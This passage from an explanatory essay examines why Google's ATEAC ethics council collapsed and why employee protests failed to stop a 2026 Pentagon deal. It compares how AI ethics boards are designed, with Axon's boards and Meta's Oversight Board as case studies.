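Google went ahead with the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, nothing in the agreement obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google could not veto particular uses and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously said about 1,000 people had signed the employees' letter by early May.

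The article gives several reasons why the protest had so little effect. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Project Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. She thought these workers had never organised well because employers had usually treated them generously. She added that Google had learned from Project Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. These restrictions matter when comparing the protest with 2019, when employees used internal message boards to discuss James's record and criticise her appointment.

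The DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues were unaware of the contract because Google had never clearly told them about it. In 2019, by contrast, employees could read the names of all eight council members on the company's blog.

Google could also argue that it was doing nothing unusual, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by calling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Even if Google's management sympathised with the letter, it would have had to consider what happened to Anthropic.

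Individual employees could still reach Google's leaders. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes objecting to Google's role in the US Department of Homeland Security's supply chain. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, suggested writing directly to Pichai and the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud. The employee wrote to them and later left the company.

Employees' influence may have fallen less since 2019 than these two outcomes suggest. Google gave up very little when it closed ATEAC, which earned no money and had not yet met. If it had refused the Pentagon in 2026, it might have lost contracts and faced the same treatment as Anthropic. Project Maven is a better comparison because it was also a military contract, though far more employees signed the letter against it.

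## What the episode showed about external ethics boards

In April 2019, just after ATEAC closed, MIT Technology Review asked fourteen experts where Google had gone wrong and what it should do next. *How to design an AI ethics board*, a later paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sorts a company's choices into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether those bind the company, and what resources it has. The issue came up again in 2026, when employees asked Google for a standing ethics board.

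ATEAC was weak on all five. Google's choice of members did the most to end it, and its vagueness about the council's job and the lack of a charter made the collapse easier. The council's lack of power and resources would have mattered only if it had survived.

### Responsibilities

*How to design an AI ethics board* lists six jobs a board might do: advise the company's directors, oversee the release of AI models, help assess particular risks, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers. ATEAC's mandate came closest to interpreting principles, though the planned test of a face recognition policy was more like reviewing risk management. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute told MIT Technology Review that companies should be "transparent and specific" about what their boards do. Otherwise, she said, the public cannot tell a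 moral compass from "just another rubber stamp".

Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, thought the trouble began with Google's AI Principles. Academics, campaigners and senior technology workers had told him that the Principles were flexible enough that Google would not have to compromise its long-term growth, partly because Google had not properly defined how it would enforce them. Google's deletion of its pledge against weapons work in 2025 supports this worry, because a council that could only interpret the Principles would have lost its best argument against such work.

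Google's vagueness about what the council would do probably played a small part in its collapse. If Google had said at the start that eight outsiders would spend a day criticising a draft policy, some employees might have cared less about who the outsiders were. The organisers of the open letter would still have objected, because they thought the invitation itself honoured James.

### Legal structure

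A company can set up a board as a separate legal entity and sign a contract with it. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, this makes the board more independent and lets its decisions bind the company, which is why few companies are likely to do it. Boards made up of employees are easier to control, and managers can disband them at any time.

ATEAC's members came from outside Google, but the council was no more secure than an internal committee. Walker announced no charter, contract or separate entity, and nothing Google had published stopped it from closing the council at will. A charter could have required Google to consult the members before closing the council, or to let them meet once first. Either rule would have given the company time to consider other responses, though a charter would not have prevented the protest.

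### Membership

The first appointments can decide whether a board survives, and *How to design an AI ethics board* cites ATEAC as a warning. It recommends that a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the members. Richardson wanted companies to publish their selection criteria. Irina Raicu wondered who inside Google had chosen ATEAC's members, because she thought that decision also needed a range of views.

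Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, made the most practical suggestion. She told MIT Technology Review that failing to tell the whole group who they would be working with was "a huge mistake", and that experts should ask about their colleagues before they accept a seat. Sharing the list of members would have taken Google almost no effort. If Floridi had seen it before the launch, he could have objected to James in private, while the company could still change the list without dismissing anyone.

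Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, thought the council had too few ethicists. He compared it to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Google's biographies of the members list only one philosopher, Floridi, but Bryson had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996 and helped write the UK research councils' Principles of Robotics in 2010. The shortage did not cause the collapse, since James would still have been a member if there had been more philosophers. It might have mattered later, if the council had gone on to decide which errors in a face recognition system were unfair as well as frequent.

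The absence of affected communities helped cause the collapse, because the open letter had asked Google to put them at the centre of its decisions. Joy Buolamwini, who signed the letter, argued that companies need people who are "experts on their own lived experiences" as well as conventional experts. She proposed that Google pay communities to review its products, and that it and other companies in the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, spend a share of their profits on AI ethics research. Community reviews would have suited Google's problem better than adding another council member, since no single person can speak for all trans people or all immigrants.

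Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness suggested a stricter rule that would base the board's work on international human rights law and exclude anyone with "a record of being discriminatory or abusive". Google would still have needed someone to decide whether James's opposition to the Equality Act was discriminatory, a question its employees were already arguing about.

### Decision-making

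Gregory also said that a board must have the authority "to say no to projects". Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its work on Project Maven, told O'Brien and Lerman that companies whose oversight bodies cannot restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all".

A veto would not have saved ATEAC, because employees who did not want James to advise Google would have objected even more strongly to giving her a vote on its products. The council's lack of power would have begun to matter after the first meeting, if the members had found a serious fault in the face recognition policy and Google had ignored it.

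An ethics board can have more than an advisory role without holding a veto. Boing Boing reprinted one proposal, apparently from Vox, in which the board would publish specific recommendations and Google would say whether it followed them and why. Google had promised only a report summarising the council's discussions. A duty to reply would have left every decision with the company but made it embarrassing to reject good advice without giving a reason. Members of an advisory board can also resign in public, and employees who agree with them can threaten to leave. Even a contract that makes a board's decisions binding has limits, because the company can defy a decision and accept the legal consequences.

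### Resources

Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products. She argued that software companies develop products in short cycles and need ethical advice at the same pace. Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company* quotes Piper's similar objection that members could not understand Google's work in four meetings. The article says such flaws would probably have brought the council down anyway, or left it as "just another Silicon Valley AI PR project". The second outcome is more likely, because the protests were not about the meeting schedule and a weak board can last for years if it embarrasses no one.

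The number of meetings is also a poor guide to a board's influence. The first AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, yet it changed several of the company's plans. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, organised the board's meetings, did research and drafted its reports. Google never announced similar support for ATEAC. Without it, ATEAC's members would have depended largely on what Google chose to tell them.

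### Whether any company board can work

Some of the experts thought better design would not help much. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University told MIT Technology Review that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and offer insight at best and cover at worst. She wanted society to empower companies' antagonists instead of relying on "friendly in-house partnerships". Adam Greenfield, author of *Radical Technologies*, could not imagine any panel's advice overriding what the market demands, and thought it might be for the best that the "fig leaf" was gone.

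Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, offered a reason for this pessimism. He said companies are happy to treat ethics as daily work, such as running a tool that detects bias, but are "terrified" of treating it as a judgment about justice, which might require them to abandon a product line.

Others saw some value in company boards. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told O'Brien and Lerman that such efforts were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", although a company's chief executive ultimately decides which suggestions to adopt. He said it was not yet clear whether companies would follow the advice. Bryson hoped that Google would find another way to work through hard problems with outsiders.

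Greenfield's claim is too strong, because companies do sometimes give up sales because of ethical advice. Google's internal reviewers were already holding back a face recognition service, and Axon accepted similar advice from its ethics board. Jones has the better case, since Google's employees, acting as antagonists, had made the company drop Project Maven and then ATEAC, while the council never had the chance to change anything. But antagonism is not a reliable check either, as employees failed to stop the Pentagon deal in 2026.

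### The charge of ethics washing

Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, saw ATEAC as part of an industry trend he called "ethics-washing". He described this to O'Brien and Lerman as an attempt to "pretend like you're doing ethical things" for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He considered it self-regulation under another name. He wanted Google to adopt principles with firm commitments, outside oversight and checkpoints where others could hold it to account.

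Wagner's charge is about motive, which is hard to prove. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, propose a test based on behaviour. They count a company as ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics without acting on it, and they argue that an ethics office with no power is merely symbolic. They say an office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work.

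Biddle and colleagues judge that ATEAC was not central and would not have become so if it had lasted longer. This seems right, since no product was waiting for the council's approval. But they do not conclude that every company with a powerless ethics office is ethics washing, and they accept that such an office might do some good, for instance by prompting researchers to consider harms they would otherwise have missed. Axon's first board shows how much good is possible, because it influenced real products even though it was hardly central either, as Axon carried on after most of the members left.

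The best evidence against the charge that the council was only for show is its planned review of Google's draft policy on face recognition. If Google had wanted only appearances, it would have chosen less outspoken members and shown them a finished policy.

On the other side, Google accepted no duty to follow the advice or even to answer it. It also publicised the members' names before they had done any work, and closed the council as soon as the publicity turned bad. If Google had valued the advice highly for its own sake, it could have put up with a few more weeks of criticism. There is no direct evidence that it created the council to avoid regulation. Most likely, Google wanted useful criticism, but not enough to accept damage to its reputation. That motive is less cynical than the one Wagner described, but it would still have been a poor basis for a board that might have to tell Google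 to give up a profitable product.

### Axon's boards

Axon and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up boards that lasted long enough to be tested. The details of Meta's board are as of 2023.

| | ATEAC | Axon's first board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 12 in 2022 | 22 |
| Who chose the first members | Google | Axon | A formation committee |
| Legal form | No separate entity announced | Advisory board with operating principles | A trust and a limited liability company |
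| Pay | None, according to Piper | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting and travel | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| Power | Advice | Advice, with a promise of consultation | Binding decisions on content |

Axon's board had an early success in 2019, when it recommended that the company keep face recognition off its body cameras and Axon promised to comply, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers.

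In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, the members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out safeguards for the trial, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police first get approval from legislators.

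Shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, alongside cameras that would stream live video. The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, which its operating principles required. Nine members resigned within a week. *How to design an AI ethics board* gives the board's size as eleven, but twelve members had voted on the trial.

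Like Google, Axon appointed its first members directly, so a company can choose its own advisers without causing the board to fail. In 2020 it added three people with experience in research and in ethics and civil rights groups, which critics had found lacking on ATEAC. The members' independence was clearest when they left, because Axon could not stop them from publishing their reasons for opposing the trial. But they could not enforce Axon's promise to consult them. A written duty to consult, which ATEAC lacked, makes a breach obvious but does not prevent it.

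Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council later in 2022, with members in the United States and Britain. Its job is narrower: according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, it advises on a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon (2025) described working with the council as central to its community work, and said it had adopted a framework for responsible product development in 2024. The council resembles ATEAC in its limited role. Its survival suggests that a modest advisory council can last if the company describes the job plainly and chooses members with relevant experience, but it is less clear whether the council can stop a product.

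In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that could detect some 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the evidence, and objected that the company and the police were going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

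The project received some local scrutiny. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that Edmonton's police commission had reviewed it that September without objecting. But Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission.

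Axon therefore followed the first board's advice on face recognition for about six years, including more than three after most of its members had resigned. That is a substantial achievement for a body with no formal power. But Axon stopped following the advice once it decided that the technology was ready, and by then the people who had given the advice could object only through the press.

### Meta's Oversight Board

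Meta gave its Oversight Board much stronger protection than Google gave ATEAC. Meta pays several years of funding in advance to a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. As of 2023, the board's annual budget was $20 million. Meta appoints the trustees, so the arrangement is not fully independent, but Meta cannot easily cut off the money during a dispute.

Appointments are also further from the company's control. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, a committee of the board selects new members after checking their backgrounds, and the public can suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice. The paper recommends that boards remove a member only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct. Under such a rule, Google could have told its employees that it could not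 remove James itself. Many would still have been angry with the company for appointing her, but they would have had a procedure for seeking her removal, and Google would have had a reason not to close the council.

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board* identified it as the only ethics board with binding power. It shows that a large technology company can let outsiders make some decisions, but these are unusually easy to hand over because each concerns particular content, which Meta can restore or remove without giving up a product. ATEAC's first subject was a policy on a whole technology, and the board that Google's employees requested in 2026 would have evaluated military contracts. A binding decision on either could hurt Google's business far more than a ruling on a Facebook post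 hurts Meta's, so Meta's example suggests that a board with binding power over such matters is possible but unlikely.
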